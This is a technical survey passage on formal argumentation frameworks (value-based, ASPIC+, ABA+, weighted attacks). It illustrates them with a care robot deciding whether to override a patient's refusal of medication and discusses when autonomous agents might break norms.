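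Attaching values to arguments can also produce a unique answer by letting an audience ignore a factual claim. Frolov (2022), in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, analyses an eleven-argument dispute about vaccination. Dung's framework gives two preferred extensions, one with all the arguments for vaccination and one with all the arguments against. Frolov labels every argument for vaccination with public safety and every argument against it with personal safety, and each audience then accepts exactly one side. But one of the sceptic's arguments, that one more vaccination would not be enough to produce herd immunity, is largely a factual claim. Because it is labelled "personal safety", an audience that puts public safety first can ignore it without considering whether it is true.

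Prajescu and Confalonieri's example has a similar weakness. A customer sues a bank for a refund. The bank argues that he negligently shared his credentials, and he argues that someone hacked his account. The example assigns the value of due diligence to the bank's argument and customer protection to the customer's. The two arguments attack each other, so a court's ranking of values would settle what happened to the account. Under Bench-Capon's rule, both arguments would count as facts, and the tie would remain until someone investigated.

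### When an ignored attack leaves both sides standing

Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain failed attacks with an everyday choice. If Sarah buys a new car, she will not be able to go on holiday, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. If she prefers the holiday, the attack fails and she can make do with her old car. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the attack succeeds and he gives up the holiday.

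The formal result is right for Jeremy but wrong for Sarah. Once the evaluation deletes the failed attack, nothing connects the two arguments, so her preferred extension contains both. This implies that she should buy the car and go on the holiday, but she cannot do both. The same thing happened in the insulin case, where an audience that ranks life first accepts both Necessity and Ownership, although Ownership is an objection to what Necessity permits.

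Whether an extension can reasonably contain both an argument and its attacker depends on what the arguments are about. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) gives the example of two men deciding whether to give a beggar money or food. One objects that food will not help if the beggar needs medicine. The other replies that food at least cannot harm him. For an audience that prefers the first man's values, the reply fails as an attack, and the extension contains both statements. This is acceptable because both can be true. But a person cannot both buy and not buy a car, and an abstract framework cannot distinguish the two cases.

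Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept the coexistence and see some merit in it. In their model of a debate about road deaths, one argument is that the government should install speed cameras to save lives, and another is that it should not, because cameras intrude on privacy. An audience that ranks life above freedom accepts both. They call the privacy argument "ineffective": nobody has defeated it, so people should acknowledge it, but they should not act on it. It can still matter. If the government could also afford to educate drivers, and this would save lives too, they would favour education because it leaves no privacy objection outstanding. (The objection about cost would need the same treatment, unless having the money removes it.)

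This fits how people often think about hard choices. A nurse who gives a drug despite its side effects may still see them as a reason for regret or extra care afterwards. But a robot that reads its instructions from an extension containing both "install" and "do not install" also needs a record of which attacks the evaluation ignored.

A simpler remedy, proposed by Souhila Kaci, is to make every attack mutual. If the holiday also attacks the car, Sarah's preference for the holiday lets it defeat the car, and only the holiday remains. This always works for a pair of incompatible actions, because an audience cannot rank each value above the other, so at most one of the two attacks can fail. The graph of G and R is safe for this reason. However, Modgil and Prakken report in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) that mutual attacks still lead to inconsistency when the arguments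 are built in classical logic. They also argue that some attacks should run only one way. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object removes that reason, but the object looking red is no objection to the claim about the light.

Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic proposed reversing an attack when it fails, so that the preferred argument defeats its attacker. Sarah's holiday then defeats the car even if the modeller drew only an attack from the car to the holiday. In Christie's version of the insulin case, an audience that ranks life first would accept Necessity and Poverty and reject Ownership. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that reversing attacks removes the distinction between an argument that someone has refuted and one that people must acknowledge but do not follow.

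Modgil and Prakken think both repairs are made in the wrong place. They discuss an example from Amgoud and Vesic in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a child argues that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's does not attack the child's because its conclusion is about the price. The expert is more reliable, so the attack fails and both arguments survive. Modgil and Prakken reply that the graph omits a smaller argument within the expert's, that the violin is a Stradivarius, which directly contradicts the child's. This smaller argument defeats the child's because the expert is more reliable, and this solves the problem without reversing the attack.

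Under certain assumptions about the logic and the preferences, if an attack on an argument fails, either part of that argument defeats the attacker or the argument can be extended into one that does. For example, Sarah cannot have both the holiday and the car, so her reasons for the holiday also give her an argument against buying the car.

Modgil and Prakken also change the definition of a conflict-free set so that it may not contain any attacks, even failed ones. Without the extra structure, this change does not help Sarah. Neither of her arguments has a defeater, but they can no longer belong to the same set, so she gets two preferred extensions and her preference for the holiday has no effect. This is a strong reason to examine the internal structure of arguments, at least when the arguments recommend actions. A designer who has only the abstract graph can avoid the worst results by drawing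 every conflict between incompatible actions as a mutual attack.

### Arguments that promote several values

Bench-Capon's function val gives each argument exactly one value, but an action often serves more than one. Suppose the medication also causes nausea, and let R′ be the argument that the robot should withhold it because the patient has refused it and it will make them sick. R′ promotes both autonomy and non-maleficence. If an audience ranks non-maleficence first, beneficence second and autonomy third, should G or R′ prevail?

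Kaci and van der Torre let an argument promote any number of values, including none. A statement such as "autonomy is preferred to beneficence" then compares two sets of arguments, and they distinguish three readings:

- Every argument for autonomy is preferred to every argument for beneficence. This is what Bench-Capon's framework assumes.
- At least one argument for autonomy is preferred to every argument for beneficence.
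- Every argument for autonomy is preferred to at least one argument for beneficence.

None of these three readings helps with R′. They coincide because each value has only one argument. Ranking non-maleficence above beneficence requires preferring R′ to G, and ranking beneficence above autonomy requires the reverse, so no preference order satisfies both.

Consistent statements usually leave some arguments unplaced, and Kaci and van der Torre offer two default rules for placing them. The optimistic rule, which goes with the second reading, puts each argument as high as the statements allow. The pessimistic rule, which goes with the third, puts each as low as they allow. The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose the patient has not refused, and the framework contains three arguments: the robot should knock before entering (autonomy), it should give the medication (beneficence), and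 it should not give it, because of the nausea (non-maleficence). The last two attack each other. The audience has said only that autonomy outranks beneficence. Under the optimistic rule, the nausea argument ranks at the top with the argument for knocking, and it defeats the argument for medication. Under the pessimistic rule, it ranks level with the argument for medication, and the grounded extension contains only the argument for knocking, so it no longer supports withholding the drug.

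Splitting R′ into two arguments, R for the refusal and N for the nausea, may be simpler. Each has one value and is in mutual conflict with G. For the audience above, N defeats G and the extension is {N, R}. However, splitting does not let reasons accrue, so G defeats R and N separately if the audience ranks beneficence first.

### Rankings without degrees

A ranking also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Whether the medication is a vitamin tablet or insulin, the refusal prevails if autonomy outranks beneficence, and the robot overrides the patient if the order is reversed. Few people would endorse either policy for both medications.

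One way around this is to divide a value into levels. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this in their puzzle about the farmer crossing the river. Rowing a possession back to the starting bank is a smaller setback than returning to a position already visited, so they treat the two as separate values and rank one above the other. For the care robot, an audience could rank saving a life first, autonomy second and minor benefits to health third. The robot would then override a refusal of insulin but not of a vitamin tablet. But someone has to decide where the levels begin, and each new level multiplies the number of possible rankings.

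Another approach lets arguments challenge the ranking itself. In Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, an argument can attack an attack. The claim that autonomy matters more than beneficence becomes an argument that attacks the attack from G on R. The opposite claim attacks the attack from R on G, and the two claims attack each other. An audience's ranking is a further argument that resolves this conflict. A clinician could object to a ranking in a particular case, for instance because the patient will die without the dose, and the objection would appear in the same graph. A program can translate the extended framework into an ordinary Dung framework by adding arguments such as "G defeats R". This approach makes the priorities traceable, but it still does not measure how far one value outweighs another.

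### Adding claims to the labels

In Jeromela's semi-abstract framework, each argument has a value and a claim, and the claim is a formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The reasons for the claim stay abstract. Jeromela's bachelor's thesis takes the idea of attaching claims from Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller and combines it with Bench-Capon's values.

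A program can use the claims to find attacks that the modeller missed. For example, an argument that attacks "the patient needs a tablet or an injection" must also attack "the patient needs a tablet", because anyone who rejects the weaker claim must also reject the stronger one. Corsi and Fermüller studied several such principles. A set of eight reproduces classical propositional logic. Jeromela's worked example uses a smaller set of five, which Corsi and Fermüller found more plausible.

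In Jeromela's version, an inferred attack applies only to arguments with the same value as the original target. If the first claim promotes beneficence, the program adds an attack on "the patient needs a tablet" where that claim also promotes beneficence, but not where it promotes justice. This is hard to defend if the objection is factual, because evidence that the patient needs neither treatment counts against the claim whatever value it promotes.

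The thesis also considers how an autonomous vehicle should behave when it cannot avoid an accident. Jeromela represents this dilemma in Dung's framework and then in Bench-Capon's, adding complications to show the advantages of values. Jeromela meant to go further with the semi-abstract framework, but found that propositional logic could not express the dilemma's claims satisfactorily, and so could not apply the framework.

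## Structured frameworks: building arguments from rules

In an abstract graph, the designer decides which arguments attack which. A structured framework derives these attacks from the content of the arguments. One widely used framework, ASPIC+, grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, not a system in itself. The user chooses the logic, premises, rules and preferences, and the framework's definitions then determine the arguments and attacks. The result is a Dung graph, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics still apply.

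### From premises and rules to arguments

ASPIC+ has two kinds of premise and two kinds of rule:

- *Axioms* are certain, and nobody can attack them.
- *Ordinary premises* may turn out to be false, so they are open to attack.
- *Strict rules*, written with →, guarantee their conclusion if everything to the left of the arrow is true.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, create only a presumption in favour of their conclusion.

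A defeasible rule can also have a name, which is a statement in the same language and means "this rule applies here".

A premise on its own is an argument. If there are arguments for everything to the left of a rule's arrow, applying the rule gives a new argument for what is on the right. The smaller arguments inside a larger one are its sub-arguments.

The care robot needs three ordinary premises: *helps* (the medication would very likely improve the patient's health), *refused* (the patient said no) and *failed* (the patient failed a capacity assessment). It also needs four defeasible rules, in which ¬ means "not":

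- d1: helps ⇒ give
- d2: refused ⇒ ¬give
- d3: failed ⇒ incapable
- d4: incapable ⇒ ¬d2

The conclusion of d4 is about another rule. If the patient lacks capacity, the refusal no longer counts as a reason for withholding the medication.

| Argument | How it is built | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | premise | helps |
| G | G1 and d1 | give |
| R1 | premise | refused |
| R | R1 and d2 | ¬give |
| C1 | premise | failed |
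| C2 | C1 and d3 | incapable |
| C | C2 and d4 | ¬d2 |

### Three ways to attack

Argument A *undermines* argument B if A's conclusion contradicts one of B's ordinary premises. It *rebuts* B if its conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule used in B. It *undercuts* B if it concludes that a defeasible rule used in B does not apply. An attack on a sub-argument is also an attack on every argument built on it.

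G and R therefore rebut each other, and C undercuts R. R does not attack C, because "¬give" contradicts nothing in C. In the abstract graph, the direction of the attack between C and R depended on how the designer had worded R, but here it follows from the rules. A designer who thinks a refusal presupposes capacity would instead write a presumption that adults have capacity and a rule that a refusal *by someone with capacity* is a reason to withhold. C2 and the presumption would then rebut each other. The designer still has to choose, but a clinician can now read the choice and dispute it.

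The three kinds of attack also separate objections that an abstract graph would draw as identical arrows. Suppose someone wants to challenge the finding of incapacity:

- The hospital discovers that the assessment belongs to a different patient. This undermines C1.
- Relatives give evidence that the patient understands the decision. This rebuts C2.
- The patient was sedated during the assessment. This undercuts d3, because failing a test under sedation says little about capacity.

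Each objection calls for a different check: of the record, of the patient, or of how the test was done.

Nobody can attack the conclusion of a strict rule directly, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with something earlier in the argument. An argument also attacks others only through its final conclusion. If someone extends R with "so the robot should put the tablets back in the trolley", R still attacks G but the longer argument does not. Modgil and Prakken defend this restriction in their general account of preferences. Nobody in a real debate would object with the longer argument, and if every extension counted as a further attacker, an argument could have infinitely many attackers.

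### From attacks to defeats

Suppose A attacks B at the sub-argument B′. If A undercuts B, it defeats B regardless of preferences. If A rebuts or undermines B, it defeats B unless B′ is strictly preferred to A. A is compared with B′, where the conflict lies, rather than with the whole of B. For example, the relatives' evidence is compared with C2 rather than C.

Undercutters get different treatment because they already encode a preference. C is a reason not to infer "¬give" from the refusal, so letting someone ignore C because they prefer R would contradict C. Treating undercutters this way has much the same effect as Bench-Capon's requirement that every audience rank facts above values, but C does not need a special label.

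A designer could abuse the exemption, though, by writing a value judgment as an undercutter, such as the rule "if the illness is serious, the refusal does not count". Only a further argument against the rule could then override it, regardless of how values are ranked.

A priority between d1 and d2 represents the audience's values. Suppose the audience ranks autonomy first, which makes d2 stronger, and that this makes R preferred to G. Without C, R defeats G and the robot withholds the medication. With C, R is defeated and G is reinstated, so the extension contains every argument except R. The robot gives the medication but, because R1 is in the extension, still accepts that the patient refused it. The abstract version had only one node for the refusal and rejected it entirely.

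### Last link or weakest link

Users generally rank rules and premises rather than whole arguments, so ASPIC+ has to derive a ranking of arguments from those rankings. Modgil and Prakken define two ways to do this. The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rules used in each argument, and compares premises only if neither argument uses any defeasible rules. The *weakest-link* principle compares all the uncertain elements of each argument, which are its ordinary premises and defeasible rules. When both arguments contain both kinds, one is weaker if it has a premise weaker than all of the other's premises and a rule weaker than all of the other's rules.

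One example is a professor who snores in a library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and misbehaviour is a reason to deny access, but being a professor is a reason to allow it. Suppose the rule about denying access is the strongest, the rule about professors comes next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. Suppose also that the evidence of snoring is weaker than the evidence that the person is a professor. The last-link principle compares only the two rules about access, so the professor has to leave. The weakest-link principle also considers the evidence and the weak rule that snoring is misbehaviour, so the professor can stay.

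Some researchers prefer the last-link answer here because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. But Modgil and Prakken give a second example with the same form. Someone was apparently born in Scotland, so they are probably Scottish and therefore probably like whisky, but they are also a fitness lover, so they probably don't. In this case, doubts about the early steps should surely carry through to the conclusion. This suggests using the last-link principle for reasoning about norms and the weakest-link principle for reasoning about facts.

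Most arguments about what to do combine factual inferences with rules about how to act. Suppose the robot's sensor reads a high temperature. This suggests an infection, which is a reason to give an antibiotic, but the patient refuses it. The hospital ranks the rule to treat infections above the rule to respect refusals. However, the inference from temperature to infection is weaker than either rule, and the sensor is less reliable than the robot's record of the refusal. The robot therefore gives the drug under the last-link principle but withholds it under the weakest-link principle.

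Under last link, a factual claim counts in full unless it is successfully challenged, so a shaky diagnosis can override a clear refusal. Under weakest link, doubt about the facts weakens any duty that depends on them. That seems better in this case, but it could be disastrous if the doubtful diagnosis were a heart attack and the competing rule were about visiting hours. Weakest link also requires the hospital to rank a diagnostic rule against a moral one, and it is unclear what such a ranking would mean. A designer might use weakest link to settle the facts and last link to make the final choice, but would have to check that the combination still gives consistent results.

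Arguments with several premises or last rules can be compared in two ways. The comparison described above, which Modgil and Prakken call elitist, ranks an argument as weaker if even one of these elements is weak. A democratic comparison does so only if every one of the argument's elements is weaker than some element of the other argument. Modgil and Prakken show that under the democratic comparison, an argument with one weak premise may avoid being ranked lower if it also has a second, unranked premise, even a redundant one.

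### Keeping the conclusions consistent

A robot cannot act on instructions that contradict each other. Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed four requirements in 2007, known as the rationality postulates:

- *Sub-argument closure*: an extension that contains an argument also contains all its sub-arguments.
- *Closure under strict rules*: anything that follows from an extension's conclusions by strict rules alone is also one of its conclusions.
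- *Direct consistency*: no two conclusions of an extension contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction follows from its conclusions by strict rules.

A designer can easily violate them by accident. Suppose a designer adds a defeasible rule that the robot should crush tablets into the food of patients who dislike the taste, and a strict rule that crushing a tablet into someone's food is giving it to them (crush → give). The designer ranks d2, the rule about refusals, above the rule about crushing, and uses last link. If we leave G and C aside, the argument for crushing extends to an argument for "give", which attacks R but is too weak to defeat it. R cannot attack back, because a strict rule produced "give". Nothing defeats either argument, so the only extension contains the conclusions that the robot should crush the tablet into the food, give the medication, and not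 give it.

This has the same form as an example in Modgil and Prakken's tutorial, where someone who wears a ring and is a party animal is inferred to be both a bachelor and not a bachelor. Adding the *transposition* of the strict rule, ¬give → ¬crush, solves the problem. R then extends to an argument against crushing, which defeats the argument for crushing. Transposition also turns Sarah's reasons for going on holiday into an argument against buying the car.

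Allowing attacks on strict conclusions instead would let R attack "give" directly, but the robot would still have impossible instructions if all the rules were equally strong. One extension would contain both "crush" and "¬give" and leave out "give", even though "give" follows from "crush".

Modgil and Prakken prove that all four postulates hold for every complete extension, and therefore for grounded, preferred and stable ones, under three conditions:

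1. The axioms do not lead to a contradiction by strict rules.
2. The strict rules include all their transpositions, or satisfy a similar condition called contraposition.
3. The preference ordering is "reasonable". Roughly, arguments made only of axioms and strict rules come first, adding a strict step does not change an argument's strength, and there are no cycles of preference.

Last link and weakest link both give reasonable orderings. Without any strict rules or axioms, as in d1 to d4, the postulates hold under any ordering. The postulates do not test whether the instructions are good, so all four would still hold with a rule that robots should restrain any patient who refuses medication.

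### Assumption-based argumentation

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) has fewer parts: a language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a *contrary* for each assumption. All the uncertainty is in the assumptions. One set of assumptions attacks another if the first set, together with the rules, implies the contrary of an assumption in the second, so there is only one kind of attack. The semantics then determines which sets of assumptions are acceptable.

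For the care robot, let "helps" and "refused" be facts, and take three assumptions:

- b: the benefit is a good enough reason to act. Its contrary is "withhold".
- a: the refusal is a good enough reason to hold back. Its contrary is "give".
- k: the patient has capacity. Its contrary is "incapable".

ABA puts the conclusion of a rule first:

- give ← helps, b
- withhold ← refused, a, k

The set {b} attacks {a}, and {a, k} attacks {b}. The preferred extensions are {b, k} and {a, k}, which represent the familiar dilemma. If the hospital adds "incapable" as a fact, k can no longer be accepted, and {b} is the only preferred extension. The robot therefore treats the patient as having capacity unless it is told otherwise.

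*ABA+* (Čyras and Toni, 2016) adds a ranking of the assumptions. If an attack relies on an assumption ranked below the one it targets, the attack reverses. In the paper's example, Ann tells Zed that the Dutch would vote to leave the EU, and Bob tells him they would vote to stay. Zed trusts Bob more, so Ann's attack on Bob becomes an attack on Ann, and Zed accepts only what Bob says. Likewise, the robot accepts {a, k} if a ranks above b, and {b, k} if b ranks above a. An attack that relies on no assumptions never reverses, so an attack based on an established finding of incapacity succeeds under every ranking.

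Reversal preserves every conflict. Čyras and Toni prove that a set of assumptions is conflict-free with preferences exactly when it is conflict-free without them. An audience therefore cannot accept two incompatible assumptions because its preferences cancelled the attack between them. Čyras and Toni's versions of the closure and consistency postulates also hold without requiring transposition. However, this guarantee covers only conflicts between assumptions and their contraries. If the rules can produce both "p" and "¬p", the designer needs extra conditions to prevent them from being accepted together.

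Reversal works less well when several assumptions attack together. Suppose a nurse guesses that the patient is confused, and hospital policy is that confused patients cannot refuse treatment. Together these count against the refusal. The guess ranks lowest, and the policy and the refusal rank equally. The attack reverses, so the refusal now attacks the guess and the policy *as a pair*, which leaves open which of them to drop. One preferred extension keeps the refusal and the guess but drops the policy, even though the guess is the least trusted of the three. Čyras and Toni give an abstract example of this kind and propose a condition on the rules, Weak Contraposition, to deal with it. Here it would require a way to infer from the refusal and the policy that the guess is wrong. So ABA+ does not escape the need for extra rules altogether. (Baldi and colleagues' version of ABA uses weights instead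 of a ranking.)

### When the ranking is incomplete

Both ASPIC+ and ABA+ use the ranking they are given, but a robot may know only part of a nurse's ranking. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) studies versions of ASPIC+ in which some preferences are certain and others uncertain. Each way of including or leaving out the uncertain preferences is called a *completion* and gives an ordinary Dung graph.

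If the robot knows nothing about how the nurse ranks G and R, there are three possible graphs: G defeats R, R defeats G, or each defeats the other. At least one must defeat the other, because G and R rebut each other and at most one of them can be strictly preferred. The simplest abstract models of uncertainty treat each arrow as independently present or absent, so they wrongly include a fourth graph with no arrows, in which the robot could accept both "give" and "¬give".

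An accurate abstract model therefore needs constraints between the uncertain arrows. One kind requires at least one of two such arrows to be present. Another requires anything that defeats a sub-argument to also defeat the arguments built on it. Yuste-Ginel conjectures that these two kinds are always enough, but has not proved it. Most of the paper's results show that simpler models do not suffice.

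A robot could use completions to decide when to ask for help. If C is present, G is accepted in all three graphs, so the nurse's ranking makes no difference. Without C, the verdict depends on the ranking, so the robot should ask for help.

### Linking actions to values

The rule d1 goes straight from a benefit to an action, without mentioning the value that makes the benefit worth having. Atkinson and Bench-Capon supply this link with an *argument scheme*, a common pattern of reasoning with a list of critical questions for testing it. They take the idea from the philosopher Douglas Walton. One of Walton's schemes covers testimony. If someone in a position to know whether a claim is true asserts it, the claim is presumably true. Modgil and Prakken treat such a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to attacks. Asking whether the relative was in a position to know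 points to an undermining attack, while asking whether the relative is honest points to an undercutter.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme for practical reasoning has five parts. For the care robot, they might be:

- *circumstances*: the patient has an infection and has not taken the drug
- *action*: give the drug
- *new circumstances*: the patient has taken the drug
- *goal*: the infection clears up
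- *value*: beneficence

Walton's own schemes for practical reasoning included the goal of an action but not the value that the goal serves. A critic could propose another way of achieving the same goal, but had no basis for calling it better or worse. When the scheme includes the value, the critic can argue that the alternative serves a more important value, or does less damage to one.

The scheme has seventeen critical questions. These are some of them, reworded, with examples:

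| Critical question | Care robot |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Is it really an infection? |
| Will the action have the stated consequences? | Can the patient keep the drug down? |
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? | Would the patient accept a different drug? |
| Does a side effect demote another value? | Overriding the refusal demotes autonomy. |
| Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | Another patient is waiting for the robot. |
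| Is the value a legitimate one? | Is a quiet ward a good reason to sedate someone? |
| Could others act so as to change the outcome? | The patient may spit the drug out. |

The last question matters because the robot does not control the outcome alone. In the transition system that underlies the scheme, each step is therefore a *joint action*, made up of one action by every agent involved. (They need not be cooperating.) Each step carries the same +, – and = labels as in the river-crossing puzzle:

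| Robot | Patient | Result | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insists | gives in | treated | + | – |
| insists | holds firm | untreated | = | – |
| backs off | gives in or holds firm | untreated | = | + |

Let τ(q, j) be the state that results from joint action j in state q, and let δ give the label. In its formal version, the scheme gives agent i a reason to take part in j in the initial state q₀ if

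τ(q₀, j) = q₁, the goal changes from false to true or from true to false between q₀ and q₁, and δ(q₀, q₁, v) = + for some value v.

The critical questions have formal versions too. An action has a harmful side effect if δ(q₀, q₁, w) = – for some other value w. Other agents can change the outcome if another joint action j′ has agent i doing the same thing but τ(q₀, j′) ≠ τ(q₀, j). A program can therefore generate both the arguments and the objections from the table. The second row yields the objection that the robot might override the refusal and cure nothing, which was missing from the original three arguments.

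In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) use a longer list, from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, of reasons that a program can draw from such a system. The list distinguishes actions that demote a value from actions that fail to promote it, and includes reasons based on what an action makes possible, or puts at risk, on the next move. They also allow a label to depend on the action itself and not only on the states before and after it. This suits autonomy, since insisting is disrespectful whether or not the patient gives in. However, if a step affects several values, they use only the one the agent ranks highest. Mild nausea and a short delay then make no difference if the same step also affects autonomy and the agent ranks autonomy above the other values affected.

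### When to break a rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil use this machinery to argue that machines should be able to break norms. Designers usually enforce a norm either by making the forbidden action impossible or by writing an explicit rule, often with penalties. The first method is like putting bollards at a park entrance to keep vehicles out. The bollards protect the people inside, but if one of them has a heart attack, the bollards also block the ambulance, and the norm then undermines the value it was meant to serve. Penalties create a similar problem because they discourage the ambulance driver too.

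An agent that knows the purpose of a norm can notice when following it would defeat that purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the connection between norms and values with two stories, which they model with the same transition system. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father works, the son squanders his inheritance, and the father takes him back. A norm against feeding idlers makes sense if justice ranks above the idler's life, because it discourages others from living off those who work. If mercy ranks above justice, a better norm might be to help someone the first time they ask but not again.

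Their main example is the British law that drivers must keep left, which serves progress and safety. A driver finds a stationary obstacle in the lane while another car is approaching, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. For the first driver:

- Continuing or merely slowing down leads to a collision with the obstacle.
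- Stopping is safe but sacrifices progress.
- Changing lane works if the other driver stops, and causes a head-on collision if the other driver carries on.
- Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians.

Most drivers should obey the law and stop. But if no car is approaching, changing lane breaks the law without endangering anyone, and is better than either waiting or driving on the pavement. The values can therefore be used to decide both whether to break the norm and how. The care robot could make the same comparison. If a patient urgently needs a drug and will not consent, calling a nurse who can decide on treatment may serve the patient's health with less damage to autonomy than hiding the drug in food.

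The ranking alone does not settle the case of the approaching car, because the right choice depends on what the other driver is likely to do. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either building further arguments about this or calculating expected values, which requires more than a simple ranking.

Bench-Capon and Modgil's criticism of bollards applies in part to their own proposal. Bollards fail because the designer did not foresee the ambulance. Similarly, a transition system that leaves out heart attacks will not help the agent unless the agent can extend it when something unexpected happens. Bench-Capon and Modgil treat constructing the system as the first stage of the agent's reasoning, but in their examples people constructed the systems in advance. An agent that constructs a mistaken system may break a sound norm for bad reasons. Removing dangerous options may therefore be the better method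 in a small, predictable environment, where Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that it can be adequate.

Not every ranking is acceptable. It would be unacceptable, for example, for a ranking to let the ant refuse to pay the grasshopper for a summer of singing when the ant had agreed to pay and had food to spare. Bench-Capon and Modgil would look for acceptable rankings in a society's court decisions and moral stories. They expect that several may qualify, and think some variety among agents may be useful.

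### Writing the rules

The main advantage of structured frameworks is that people can identify the exact premise or rule they dispute. In the abstract graph, a clinician who thought the robot was wrong to give the medication could only say that an arrow or a node should not be there. With the rules written out, the clinician can object that the patient never failed the assessment, that failing it does not show incapacity, or that incapacity does not cancel a refusal. The program can then re-evaluate the verdict after a change to a single premise or rule. The contractualist framework and the Jiminy design both begin from explicit rules for much the same reason.

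However, the designer has to write those rules. The three-node graph became three premises, four rules and seven arguments, and longer chains can produce many more arguments than anyone wrote down. The designer also has to choose which rules are strict, add the transpositions, rank the rules and premises, and pick a way of comparing arguments. The examples of the crushed tablet and the high temperature show that a mistake in any of these steps can change what the robot does, sometimes in ways that are hard to spot by reading the rules one at a time.

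Exceptions are another difficulty. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the standard example that birds can fly. Penguins cannot, nor can injured birds, dead parrots or birds with their feet set in concrete, and however long the list, someone can always think of another case. Defeasible rules make exceptions easier to handle, because a hospital that discovers a new one can add an undercutter without changing the original rule. But until somebody adds it, the robot will apply the rule as though the exception did not exist.

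Rules do not solve the problem of accrual either. If the refusal, the nausea and the waiting patient are each too weak to defeat G, three separate rules for withholding the medication will all fail. The designer can write a fourth rule that applies when all three reasons are present and rank it above d1. But each combination of reasons may need its own rule and its own place in the ranking, which means up to seven rules for three reasons and 1,023 for ten.

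## Weights on attacks and a budget for inconsistency

A designer who uses numbers need not write a rule for every combination of reasons, because a program can add the numbers up. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) attaches a number to every attack in a Dung graph to represent how reluctant one would be to disregard that attack.

Dunne and colleagues open with the example of a family deciding whether to buy a house. It is affordable, well placed and large enough, but it has subsidence that would be too expensive to fix. The arguments for and against buying attack each other, so Dung's semantics produce the same stalemate as for G and R. Both arguments are strong, but the subsidence surely counts more heavily against buying than the location counts against walking away. This difference appears only when someone compares the two arguments, which is why Dunne and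 colleagues put weights on attacks rather than on arguments. Raising the weight of one attack also leaves other conflicts unchanged, whereas strengthening an argument affects its conflicts with all its neighbours.

### How the budget works

A weighted argument system consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks, and a function w that gives each attack a positive number. The inconsistency budget β is zero or more. A set S is a β-stable extension if, for some set of attacks D,

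the weights in D add up to at most β, and S is a stable extension of the graph without D.

The same definition works for grounded, preferred and other semantics. A budget of 0 gives back Dung's original extensions.

Suppose a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. This is an odd cycle, so it has no stable extension at budget 0. Ignoring any one attack leaves a chain, whose only stable extension contains its first and third arguments:

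| Ignored attack | Cost | What remains | Stable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| b on c | 1 | c → a → b | {b, c} |
| a on b | 2 | b → c → a | {a, b} |
| c on a | 4 | a → b → c | {a, c} |

So {b, c} appears at budget 1, {a, b} at 2 and {a, c} at 4. Ignoring two attacks only produces the same pairs at a higher price, and at budget 7 one can ignore everything and accept all three arguments. (Baldi and colleagues use this example too, but their derivation contains a slip. They obtain {a, b} at budget 3 by ignoring both a's attack on b and b's attack on c. That leaves only c's attack on a, and the stable extension is then {b, c}.)

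Dunne and colleagues prefer extensions that need a smaller budget. Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues (2012), in *Weighted Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks*, think the most useful budget is the smallest one that gives a non-empty extension. They consider a similar cycle whose attacks have weights of 3, 4 and 5, which could be votes from a group of five people. A majority supports each attack, so majority voting keeps the whole cycle and the grounded extension is empty. Ignoring the attack with the fewest votes makes the grounded extension non-empty.

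### The care robot on a budget

A larger budget can make the verdict less clear. Suppose R's attack on G has weight 9 and G's attack on R has weight 7. With no budget, the grounded extension is empty. With a budget of 7, the robot can ignore G's attack, which makes {R} a grounded extension. With a budget of 9, it can ignore R's attack instead, so {G} also becomes a grounded extension and the dilemma returns.

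Choosing the smallest useful budget avoids this and selects {R}, but only under grounded semantics. Preferred and stable semantics already return {G} and {R} at budget 0, so the smallest useful budget is 0 and the weights have no effect.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues also use weights in a second way, which does help here. They count an argument as defended only if the counterattacks on its attacker together weigh at least as much as the original attack. G's counterattack of 7 is too weak against an attack of 9, while R's counterattack of 9 is enough against an attack of 7. This makes {R} the only preferred extension, without any budget.

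Budgets are risky when they let the robot ignore attacks from established facts. Suppose C, the finding that the patient lacks capacity, attacks R with weight 5. At budget 0 the robot accepts {C, G}, but at budget 5 it may ignore this attack, and {C, R} also becomes a preferred extension. Dunne and colleagues show that a large enough budget can free any set of arguments from attack. In Bench-Capon's framework, no audience can overrule a fact. To get the same protection here, the designer has to give attacks from established facts a weight above any budget the robot will have.

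With suitable weights, a budget can reproduce a value order. For a system of n arguments, Dunne and colleagues give weight 1 to each attack that the audience would ignore and n² + 1 to every other attack. If autonomy ranks first, G's attack on R weighs 1 and R's attack on G weighs 5, so a budget of 1 yields {R}. However, a value order cannot reproduce the result of every budget. If each attack in a three-cycle weighs 1, a budget of 3 accepts all three arguments, but no ranking can do so, because each argument would have to rank above its attacker, which is impossible in a cycle.

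### Several weak reasons against a strong one

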